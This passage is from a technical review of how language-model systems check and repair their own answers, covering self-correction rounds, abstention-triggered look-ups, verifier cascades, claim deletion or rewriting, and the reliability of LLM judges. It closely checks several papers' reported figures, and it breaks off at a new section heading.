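To use the rule, a developer needs a sample of questions that have known answers and resemble those the system will get. Reitich used measured rates to predict the final accuracy of a two-pass system on arithmetic and small systems of equations. Predictions based on average rates for all the problems were off by 12 points on the equations and 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 2 and 6 points. The rates also depend on what the prompt contains. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2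 to revise 357 programs that already worked, it broke 28 of them, compared with 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

The rule determines whether to run another pass on a whole set of questions. A system also needs a way to stop on a single answer, such as when the verifier accepts it or when a pass no longer changes it. Neither condition shows that the answer is true. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that rounds of self-critique share the same blind spots, so extra rounds are not independent evidence. If a verifier misses 30% of errors, three independent checks would let only 2.7% through, but three checks that miss the same errors would still let 30% through.

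BiVerify's stricter rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 421 cases, the first answer passed both checks, and about 19% of those answers were wrong. When a question went through four backward checks without reaching the forward check, the final answer was right only 30% of the time. BiVerify can return such an answer when it runs out of checks, but for many uses abstaining would be better, since failure to reach agreement is a sign of uncertainty.

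### Repeated passes on facts

Thought-ICS and BiVerify mostly deal with problems that a model can work through again. The selection effect should also apply to factual claims, because it arises whenever only rejected claims go through another pass. If a verifier rejects the true claim about Inger Valbak's Moon book because the encyclopedia doesn't mention it, another pass with the same encyclopedia will probably reject it again. Each pass also gives the system another chance to delete it.

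The backward check is harder to apply to factual questions. A question about Valbak's comets, unlike a math problem, doesn't contain conditions that a wrong answer is likely to violate. A second check of a factual answer would need another source of evidence to be as independent as the backward check is in math.

Some studies have measured how factual accuracy changes from pass to pass. The formula also fit Yang and colleagues' results on HotpotQA and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In Huang and colleagues' HotpotQA test, GPT-4's accuracy fell only in the second round.

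In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models far more help. Their nine tasks included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Whenever a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, wrote feedback that didn't reveal it. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Models retried only wrong answers, so the break rate was zero, and accuracy would have approached 100% if the fix rate had stayed constant.

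Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. On every task, including the factual ones, it stayed below the level the researchers estimated the models could reach if they used all the feedback. Most of the errors that Claude 3.7 still made with extended reasoning came from failing to use good feedback, not from bad feedback. The researchers found that familiarity with a subject did not explain why models failed to use feedback. A deployed system has no answer key to guide the feedback or keep correct answers from being changed, so its accuracy would probably level off sooner and could also fall.

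## Sending only uncertain answers to a second stage

The second stage of a cascade usually checks uncertain answers with a resource the first stage lacked, such as a reference work, a web search or a stronger verifier. Its benefit depends on whether the trigger selects answers that need checking and whether the added resource leads to better verdicts.

### "Unknown" as the trigger

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) built a four-step cascade for medical multiple-choice questions that relies on the model's own abstentions. They tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 questions from MedReason and 1,000 from MedQA.

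1. The model sees the question with all its options and writes out its reasoning without choosing an answer.
2. In a separate prompt for each option, it labels the option true, false or unknown. It may use only the reasoning it has just written, not other medical knowledge.
3. If it labels any option unknown, the system looks that option up in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and retrieves definitions and synonyms.
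4. The model judges all the options of that question again, with the definitions added to the prompt.

The table gives the share of options labeled correctly. An "unknown" counts as wrong.

| Test | Model | No written reasoning | After step 2 | After step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedReason | GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| MedReason | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| MedQA | GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
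| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

Writing out the reasoning helped at least as much as the second stage in every row. For GPT-5.5 on MedReason, the second stage raised the share of whole questions answered correctly from 82.9% to 92.5%. Ranjan and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept their claim that the second-stage gains came from the SNOMED definitions.

### Counting what the second stage could change

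GPT-5.5 labeled 95 of the 3,996 MedReason options unknown, and the second stage got 64 of those right, which accounts for 1.6 points of the 4.2-point gain. The other 2.6 points, or about 104 options, must come from options that the model had already labeled true or false and that shared a question with an unknown one. About 6% of all true or false labels were wrong, so these options, of which there were at most 285, would typically contain about 16 errors. Errors are probably more common in hard questions, but to explain the gain they would have to be at least six times as common among these options as elsewhere.

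The gain of 96 correctly answered questions is even harder to explain, because 95 unknown options can trigger the second stage for at most 95 questions. If a question counts as right only when all its labels are right, at most 64 questions could have become right, since each would need at least one corrected unknown option and 31 of the 95 stayed wrong. If a question counts as right whenever the correct option is marked true, practically every question that reached the second stage would have had to go from wrong to right, despite those 31 errors.

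The same count for all four tests shows a clearer problem with DeepSeek. The MedQA figures are estimates from the published percentages.

| Model and test | Options labeled unknown | Most options judged again | Net gain in right options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, MedReason | 95 | 380 | about 168 |
| GPT-5.5, MedQA | about 56 | about 224 | about 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedReason | 14 | 56 | about 92 |
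| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | about 16 | about 64 | about 72 |

On MedReason, the number of options DeepSeek judged correctly rose by more than the number the second stage could have rejudged. Ranjan and colleagues' significance test for this gain implies that roughly 240 labels changed, more than four times the possible number. The gain on MedQA was also too large, and rounding could just about account for the excess, but only if nearly every rejudged option went from wrong to right. These results therefore can't all come from the cascade as described. Perhaps the second stage also ran on questions without an unknown option, or the before and after figures come from different runs.

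### Exactly one true answer

The second-stage prompt could also explain the gains. According to the paper's description of the method, the model judges each option in isolation throughout. But the published prompt shows the model all the options together, with an instruction to compare them and a statement that exactly one is true. It also drops the ban on outside medical knowledge.

Suppose the model has labeled one option true and two false, and is unsure about the fourth. If it is then told that only one option can be true, it can label the fourth false without any new medical information. Ranjan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are more accurate when they compare options than when they judge each one alone.

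The final scores match what we would expect if the model marked exactly one option true in every question. Each wrong choice would then make two labels wrong, so 92.5% of questions right would mean 96.25% of options right, and the published figure is 96.2%. This is only weak evidence that the model did so, because the scores before the second stage are in nearly the same ratio.

To isolate the effect of the look-up, the researchers repeated the second stage without SNOMED on 100 questions. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.0%, or one option in 400. They compare this with the 4.2-point gain on the full set, not with the gain on the same 100 questions. At the usual rate, only about ten of those questions would have contained an unknown option. The 95% confidence interval for the repeat (−0.2 to +0.7 points) still excludes a gain of 4.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But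 the paper doesn't give the prompt for the repeat. If the model judged the options separately in the repeat and together in the full second stage, the look-up wasn't the only thing that changed.

The few bad look-ups serve as a small natural experiment on whether the look-ups helped. The second stage fixed 59 of the 89 unknown options with a plausible SNOMED entry (66%), and 5 of the 6 for which the look-up failed or returned something irrelevant. In one of these six cases, the question was which X-ray view best shows a perforated organ, and the look-up for "Left lateral" returned a dental term. GPT-5.5 treated the entry as an error and still labeled the option correctly. The researchers stress that over 90% of the repairs followed a plausible look-up, but so did over 90% of the failures, because nearly all the look-ups were plausible.

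Even 64 repairs out of 95 is not clearly better than labeling every unknown option false. Three of the four options in a typical question are false, so this rule would get about 71 of the 95 right if those options were a typical mix.

In the paper's main example of a model explicitly using a definition, the model gives the correct label for the wrong reason. The question asks which statement about tuberculosis bacteria is not true, and the option is "Gram positive". Given the definition, GPT-5.5 reasons that the bacteria are not reliably Gram-positive, which would make this option the answer. But it labels the option false, which matches the answer key.

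Running the joint prompt on all 1,000 questions, with and without the definitions, would show how much the look-up adds. Until then, the experiment is better evidence that comparing the options helps than that consulting SNOMED does. Comparing options would not help much with a biography, where any number of the claims can be true.

### What abstention picks out

The trigger finds only a minority of the errors. On MedReason, GPT-5.5 gave about 225 wrong labels and 95 unknowns, and DeepSeek gave about 340 wrong labels and 14 unknowns. The cascade sends a wrong label to the second stage only if the model was unsure about another option in the same question. It therefore misses confident errors, as does a check based on token probabilities. When DeepSeek judged MedQA options without written reasoning, it almost never abstained, although 13% of its labels were wrong.

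Abstention carries some information about difficulty. Ranjan and colleagues also ran the models without the "unknown" label, so they had to choose true or false. When GPT-5.5 judged the MedReason options without written reasoning, it got 88.9% right if it had to choose and 87.8% if it could abstain, which it did on 2.1% of options. Assuming its other labels stayed the same, it would have been right on about half of the options it abstained on, compared with 90% of the rest. But when it judged the options from MedReason's own expert-based explanations, it would have been right on about 84% of the options it abstained on, so abstaining mostly replaced right answers with "unknown".

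A look-up is also the wrong response to an abstention if the model already has the evidence it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter open model. In the version with small, easily searched collections, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of these the complete evidence was already in the prompt. The model abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it reached a verdict, but the system's validation rules overturned it.

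In one such case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model read the relevant sentence and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The validation rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another search could not have fixed this error, because the model already had the evidence it needed.

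Pavlíček and colleagues also tested systems that decide whether to search again. With the small collections, these systems made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search but did not consistently perform better. With the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the single search was 17 to 29 points less accurate than with the small ones, and none of the adaptive systems recovered the loss.

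*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests a second search more directly. The model read three passages, then output either a verdict or a request for more evidence. Only a request triggered a second search, which returned eight passages. This happened for 16 of 63 general claims and 17 of 55 climate claims. Compared with a single search, correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30 on the general claims and fell from 33 to 31 on the climate claims. When given the right evidence, the same model reached 87% accuracy on the general claims and 71% on the climate claims, so better retrieval would have helped far more than the second search did.

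The score can also depend on how claims that remain uncertain are handled. The medical system in *MedSNIP* (2026) searches again while the verifier abstains or reports low confidence, for up to five rounds. One version of the scoring leaves out claims that are still uncertain, so accuracy can rise simply because the hardest claims no longer count.

### PCC: choosing a route for each claim

A trigger can also decide what kind of check to run, most simply by choosing between answering and searching. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model either gives a verdict on a claim or writes a search query, depending on its confidence, and repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit. FIRE was slightly more accurate than systems that always search, and it cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average.

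Models are often overconfident when asked how sure they are. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PCC, a system that uses two measurements instead of the model's self-reported confidence.

The first measurement, certainty, is the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as its verdict:

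$$\tau = |p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}|$$

If it gives "true" 0.70 and "false" 0.20, certainty is 0.50. (If its two most probable words both mean the same verdict, PCC sets certainty to 1.)

To measure consistency, the model generates several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. A separate small model estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average contradiction score. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model has reliably learned the answer, its explanations should agree on Canberra under either assumption. Otherwise, they are more likely to support whichever assumption the model was given.

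PCC then compares both scores with fixed thresholds.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Runs a "deep search", in which an agent searches and reconsiders repeatedly |

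The tests used claims that the evidence either supports or refutes, so "not enough information" was never the right verdict. SciFact contains scientific claims, FELM-WK contains claims written by language models, and HoVER contains claims that require linking facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores below are GPT-4o's F1 scores, calculated separately for recognizing true claims and false claims.

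| Dataset | True claims, FIRE | True claims, PCC | False claims, FIRE | False claims, PCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM-WK | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

PCC did better on all six measures, and usually did better with GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini 2.5 models too. The samples were small (187 claims from SciFact and 190 from HoVER), so the three- and four-point differences could be noise, but the gain on HoVER is large. Some of that gain may come from extra searching, because PCC can run a deep search and FIRE can't. To check this, Wang and colleagues also compared the two systems using the same search module, so that they differed only in the confidence signal. PCC still scored higher, which is better evidence that its trigger works.

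PCC may not need both measurements. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the combined score matched actual accuracy more closely than self-reported confidence did. But it was the best of the four signals in only five cases, while consistency alone was best in nine.

The evidence for the separate routes is mixed too. When certainty was high and consistency low, the targeted search beat the deep search on all three datasets, by 2 to 12 points. When certainty was low and consistency high, the deep search worked better on all three according to the paper's text, but the paper's table shows the targeted search ahead on SciFact and HoVER. The system never runs a search for claims that score high on both measures, so the model's confident, consistent errors go straight into the verdict.

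### OMVV: learning which verifier to use

PCC's thresholds stay fixed, but a system that sometimes receives the true answer can adjust its thresholds as it runs. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out how to do this with two verifiers, an unreliable one that uses few resources and a reliable one that uses many.

Suppose a lightweight verifier gives an answer a probability $w$ of being right, and these probabilities are accurate on average. Assign a loss of 1 to running a more intensive second check, 10 to accepting a wrong answer and 4 to rejecting a right one. Accepting the answer then has an expected loss of $10(1-w)$, and rejecting it has an expected loss of $4w$. It is best to accept when $w$ is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.25, and run the second check in between. The lightweight verifier saves resources only if many of its scores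 fall outside that middle range. If 60% of answers are right, a verifier that scores every answer 0.6 is accurate on average but still sends them all to the second check.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this to several lightweight verifiers with a system called OMVV, which handles each answer as follows.

1. It picks one cheap verifier at random, favoring those with the best record so far.
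2. The verifier rates the answer between 0 and 1. OMVV combines the rating with the share of the other sampled answers that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the score is below a lower one. In between, it asks the "oracle", the costly verifier that it treats as always right.
4. It also asks the oracle about a small random share of the answers it accepted or rejected. Without these spot checks, it would never find out that it was accepting too many wrong answers.
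5. It uses the oracle's verdicts to adjust that verifier's thresholds and record.

OMVV judges each verifier by the loss

$$\lambda(s-g)^2 + (1-\lambda)c$$

where $s$ is the combined score, $g$ is the oracle's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $c$ is the verifier's cost and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. A verifier with lower losses gets picked more often. Despite the paper's title, OMVV has no fixed budget, and cost enters only through this loss.

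The factual test used 400 TriviaQA questions, a block of easy ones followed by a block of hard ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each. The cheap verifiers were two small Qwen models. Hajihashemi and Shen assigned them costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per answer, compared with 1.0 for the oracle. Each of the two baselines used Kiyani and colleagues' method with one of the Qwen models. All three systems aimed to keep both kinds of error below 20%.

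| System | Questions right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers sent to the oracle | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller Qwen only | 80.3% | 40% | 4% | 19% | 0.29 |
| Larger Qwen only | 80.5% | 33% | 17% | 14% | 0.34 |
| OMVV | 83.3% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 0.28 |

OMVV got 11 more questions right than the better baseline and cost slightly less than the cheaper one. Hajihashemi and Shen mainly credit its ability to switch between verifiers. But the published costs imply that it used the smaller Qwen model for about 87% of the TriviaQA answers, so it mostly did what the cheaper baseline did. OMVV also uses agreement among the five answers, which the baseline method doesn't. Agreement was a much better signal than token probabilities in the biography tests described earlier, and it may explain most of the gain here. Hajihashemi and Shen don't test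 OMVV without the agreement signal or compare it with a simple vote among the five answers.

The oracle in this test was GPT-4o acting as a judge, and its verdicts were treated as the truth. When a score fell between the thresholds, the oracle made the decision, so that decision was correct by definition. Decisions made without the oracle could still be wrong, because the spot checks didn't change them. A deployed system would have to use a web search or a human expert, and both make mistakes. The results therefore show how well OMVV rations access to a perfect checker, and accuracy with a fallible one would probably be lower.

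Both papers prove that error rates stay near their targets whatever questions arrive, but the proofs allow a margin that is wide for short runs. One term of the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}}$$

where $N$ is the number of wrong answers seen so far, $q$ is the smallest chance of a spot check and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With 500 wrong answers, 10% spot checks and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.42. A target of 20% would then guarantee only that the system accepts fewer than about 62% of wrong answers. That is how the baselines in the table could accept 33% and 40% of wrong answers without contradicting the proof.

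### What selective checking saves

If the first check costs $c_1$ per answer, the second costs $c_2$ and a share $r$ of answers reaches it, the average cost is $c_1 + rc_2$. This is less than running the second check on everything only when

$$c_1 < (1-r)c_2$$

OMVV easily meets the condition under its assigned costs. The low-cost verifiers account for about 0.11 and the oracle for about 0.17, a total of about 0.28, compared with 1.0 for asking the oracle every time. These figures exclude the cost of writing five answers per question.

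The medical cascade saves few calls in comparison. A four-option question takes five model calls before the second stage, one for the reasoning and four for the labels. The second stage judges the options together in one more call, so running it on every question would raise the total only from about 5.1 calls per question to 6, plus the look-ups. Asking the model directly to pick the right option takes one call.

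PCC generates all its explanations before deciding whether to search. With three explanations on each side, every claim requires six pieces of text and 18 contradiction scores. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a web search cost about a tenth of a cent, and FIRE with GPT-4o-mini ran roughly two searches for every three claims on one dataset. At that price, PCC could easily spend more on deciding whether to search than it saves by not searching. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of searches nor the total cost, so their claim of greater efficiency is untested.

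Another approach is to combine the scores of many weak verifiers, but Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that beating a majority vote this way can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. They trained one small model to imitate the combined score, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy on reasoning and math problems while cutting the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

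Selective checking makes the most sense when the second check is very expensive, such as a review by a specialist, and the first check's scores are decisive. On Sudoku puzzles, Kiyani and colleagues' selective system used 46% fewer second checks than a system that ran one on every step, and it solved 43.1% of the puzzles instead of 44.2%. On the hardest math problems, where the first check's scores were less decisive, it used about 29% fewer second checks, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

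## Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

Once a verifier has rejected a claim, the system can delete it, replace it with text from the source or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares all three methods on the same 916 answers, along with the unrepaired originals. Deletion left the fewest answers that a judge called faulty, but it also removed the most text, including many claims that human annotators had found nothing wrong with.

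### How the three repairs work

The answers come from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured data such as a restaurant's listing. Models wrote each answer from a source text, and people then marked every passage that the source did not support, whether or not it was true.

1. A detector reads each answer with its source and predicts whether any of it is unsupported. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for this. It flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers, and only those went on to the next step.
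2. A rule-based program splits the flagged answers into claims, 7,926 in all.
3. The verifier, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, says yes or no to whether the source supports each claim. The system turns the probabilities of the two words into a score:

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

4. Claims that score 0.50 or more stay as they are. The other 3,014 go to repair.

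The more complex repairs fall back on the simpler ones when they fail. Deletion removes every low-scoring claim. Replacement swaps in the source passage that overlaps most with the claim, and deletes the claim if that passage fails a final check. Rewriting uses a smaller Qwen model to write a new version of the claim. If that version fails the check, the system tries replacement, then deletion.

The final check is a gate that rejects any new text containing a name, number or date absent from the source. The verifier also has to approve the edited text. The gate can't stop an error made from details in the source, such as the misplaced 1938 in the Valbak example, so only the verifier could catch it.

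| What happened to the 3,014 claims | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Share of the answers' text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Even the repair method with the most options deleted more than half of the claims it received. Its advantage over replacement comes from 606 claims for which the system found an acceptable rewrite but no acceptable source passage.

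Keeping the supported part of a claim can be better than deleting the whole claim, as one published example shows. According to the source, a woman could get 15 years in prison. The answer included this prison term but also gave March 26 as the date of her arrest, which was not in the source. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct prison term. Replacement substituted the source's sentence about the prison term, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

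In another example, an answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The replacement step swapped this for an unrelated complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passed the gate because it came straight from the source, and the study's measure of retained text counts it as content kept.

### Fewer faulty answers, or just less text

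Three models judged the results. Each read a complete answer with its source and listed any unsupported passages. An answer counted as faulty if the list had at least one entry.

| Judge | Unrepaired | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

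With Qwen as judge, deletion cut the share of faulty answers by 39.2 percentage points and rewriting cut it by 28.4. With Gemma as judge, deletion cut it by 4.3 points and rewriting by 1.5. The three repairs ranked in the same order under all three judges, although the small difference between replacement and rewriting under Llama could be due to chance.

The agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the design nearly guarantees it. All the text that remains after deletion also appears in the replaced and rewritten versions, so a judge that rates the same sentence consistently can't find more faults in the deletion version than in the other two.

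Deleting claims at random would also lower these percentages, because a shorter answer gives a judge fewer sentences to object to. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not control for this, but the effect can be estimated roughly. If every claim has the same independent chance of drawing an objection, and a share $s$ of the answers drew none at first, then keeping a random share $k$ of the claims changes the share without objections to $s^k$. Deletion kept 62% of the claims. For Qwen, $0.064^{0.62}$ is about 0.18, so random deletion would have left about 82% of the answers faulty, compared with 54% for the real system. For Llama, random deletion would have left 78% faulty, compared with 65% for the real system.

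By Gemma's verdicts, 95% of answers were still faulty after the real deletion, the same share that random deletion would have left. The figure for random deletion is a crude estimate, because real answers differ in length and quality. Still, two judges' verdicts suggest that the system chose the right claims to delete, while Gemma's do not.

### Three sound claims deleted for every two unsupported ones

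The human annotations make it possible to test the verifier without relying on the judges. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotated text.

| | Annotators marked it unsupported | Annotators marked nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier flagged it | 1,035 | 1,549 |
| Verifier passed it | 171 | 4,166 |

The verifier caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (85.8%), but only 40.1% of its 2,584 flags were correct. Most were wrong because it also flagged 27% of the sound claims, which were almost five times as common as the unsupported ones.

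According to these labels, deletion substantially improves factual precision, raising the share of supported claims from 83% to 96%. This is better evidence for the method than any of the judges' percentages. However, deletion also removes more than a quarter of the supported claims.

A different threshold would not help much. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.10 would make 46.4% of the verifier's flags correct and catch 78.9% of the unsupported claims. With a single threshold for all tasks, half of the claims in answers to questions went to repair, but only a third of those in summaries did.

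The average answer had eight or nine claims, so a verifier that wrongly flags a quarter of sound claims will flag at least one in most answers. Of the 916 answers, 176 had no annotated fault, yet the system edited 147 of these (83.5%). Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Across all 176 answers, deletion kept 74.6% of the text, while rewriting kept 90.0%.

The detector limited this damage by passing 1,581 other clean answers unedited, so the system edited about 8% of all clean answers in the test set. The detector also passed 203 faulty answers, which were therefore never repaired. It was the best of five training runs, one of which produced unusable output, so a typical run would probably be less accurate at selecting answers to edit.

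Over-editing should get worse as models improve. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), the RAGTruth answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now old models. If a newer model left only 5% of its claims unsupported and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the verifier would correctly flag about 43 of every 1,000 claims and wrongly flag about 257, so only one flag in seven would be right.

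### Whether the clean answers were clean

Some of these false alarms were probably real errors that the annotators had missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*RT4CHART*, 2026) rechecked the RAGTruth test answers and found 1.68 times as many faulty ones as the original annotators had. They also cite an earlier recheck of 408 answers, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. If the *RT4CHART* count is right, roughly a third of the answers first labeled clean contain something unsupported, and the share is presumably higher among those a detector flagged.

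The new labels have weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues used a language model to find answers where it disagreed with the original annotation, and two of the researchers reviewed only those. This process would normally have missed any mistake that the model and the original annotators shared, although a spot check of 70 unreviewed answers found very few errors.

Other evidence suggests that the verifier does flag too much. *LEMON* (2026) used the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to label RAGTruth-style answers. The model's main error was marking supported text as unsupported, especially in replies to questions and descriptions of data, and clear misses were rare. People also find the task hard. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a newer dataset with long source texts, single annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, and 89%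 of the time when two of them agreed. So the verifier's true precision is probably higher than 40.1%, but nobody knows by how much.

### Rewriting sound claims into errors

When a system wrongly rejects a true claim, deleting the claim loses information, and rewriting it can make it false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tracked how often this happened with newer models. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran each of four search setups three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

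The researchers audited all 606 claims that the first check rejected, and a physician confirmed the ones they considered real errors. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. The verifier was wrong about another 235, and the other 87 agreed with a different medical source or another edition of the guidelines.

Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim, so Masimov and colleagues also followed each distinct claim to the final answer. Of 59 real errors, the system fully corrected 38 and toned down 8. Of 75 sound claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, it turned 15 into errors and weakened 17. In these cases, the rewriter was following instructions to change claims that were already sound.

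Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system cut errors about tenfold, leaving genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers. That figure counts only claims that the verifier was still rejecting at the end. The physician also reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, which is more than the 284 errors the verifier caught. The estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 95 to 963), but even at the low end, the reduction would be less than tenfold.

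### What the judges could and couldn't detect

The judges in the Leiden experiment were poor at recognizing clean answers. Of the 176 unrepaired answers without an annotated fault, Qwen labeled 45 as clean, Llama labeled 38 and Gemma labeled 4. Faults that the annotators missed may explain some of this, but the judges also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa for pairs of judges was between 0.07 and 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

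The judges agree on the order of the repairs but not on the size of the effect, because a single objection is enough to make an answer count as faulty. Gemma objected to 909 of the 916 original answers, and a judge that finds several faults in nearly every answer will usually still find one after a repair has removed the rest. After rewriting, Qwen counted 260 fewer faulty answers and Gemma only 14 fewer, a difference of almost a factor of 19. Mulakkayala and colleagues say that the judges' estimates differ by up to about a factor of nine, which is correct for deletion but not for rewriting.

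Mulakkayala and colleagues note a further problem with the Qwen judge, which is that it belongs to the same model family as the verifier. Both are in fact Qwen-2.5-32B with different prompts. The judge is therefore likely to miss the verifier's false alarms and oversights, which would make the repair look better than it was. Measured gains were indeed largest under the Qwen judge, so the Llama figures (26.1 points for deletion and 20.9 for rewriting) are a safer guide, though the Llama judge also marked most clean answers as faulty.

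A judge from another family isn't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. When one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made them too. It often overrated models from its own developer the most.

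The cardiology study found the same thing with verifiers. Masimov and colleagues gave the rejected claims and the same guideline passages to GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the original verifier. GPT-5.4 repeated 113 of the 235 false alarms (48%), yet it rejected only 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted. A system that acted only when both models rejected a claim would have been right 61% of the time instead of 47%, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 real errors.

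Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking whether evidence supports a claim. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### Making a doubtful claim less specific

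Deleting a claim also removes any parts of it that the model is confident about. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes making the claim vaguer instead. If the Valbak draft says that she discovered two comets and the model isn't confident about the number, the system could write that she discovered at least one.

The method needs no outside evidence. The model splits its answer into claims and gives a confidence rating for each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. The model then joins the remaining claims into a text.

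To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They use the number of things it could be true of:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of entities that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of entities of that type})}$$

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the London claim with the England one keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

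The study tested five models on biographies and other topics, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. When answers retained the same amount of information, those with vaguer claims had fewer errors than those with claims deleted. Summarized across all levels of retained information, the error rate of the vaguer answers was lower by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other topics. The formula for retained information is limited because it measures how rare a fact is, and a reader may not care about rare facts.

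Goren and colleagues therefore also tested usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs of original and edited answers, three times each, without being told which was which. It preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For answers by GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, the edited version won 3 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 12. In many of the losses, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. That fits the break-even formula. The samples are small, at 20 pairs per model, and one person who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's majority verdict on 25.

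### What people thought of repaired answers

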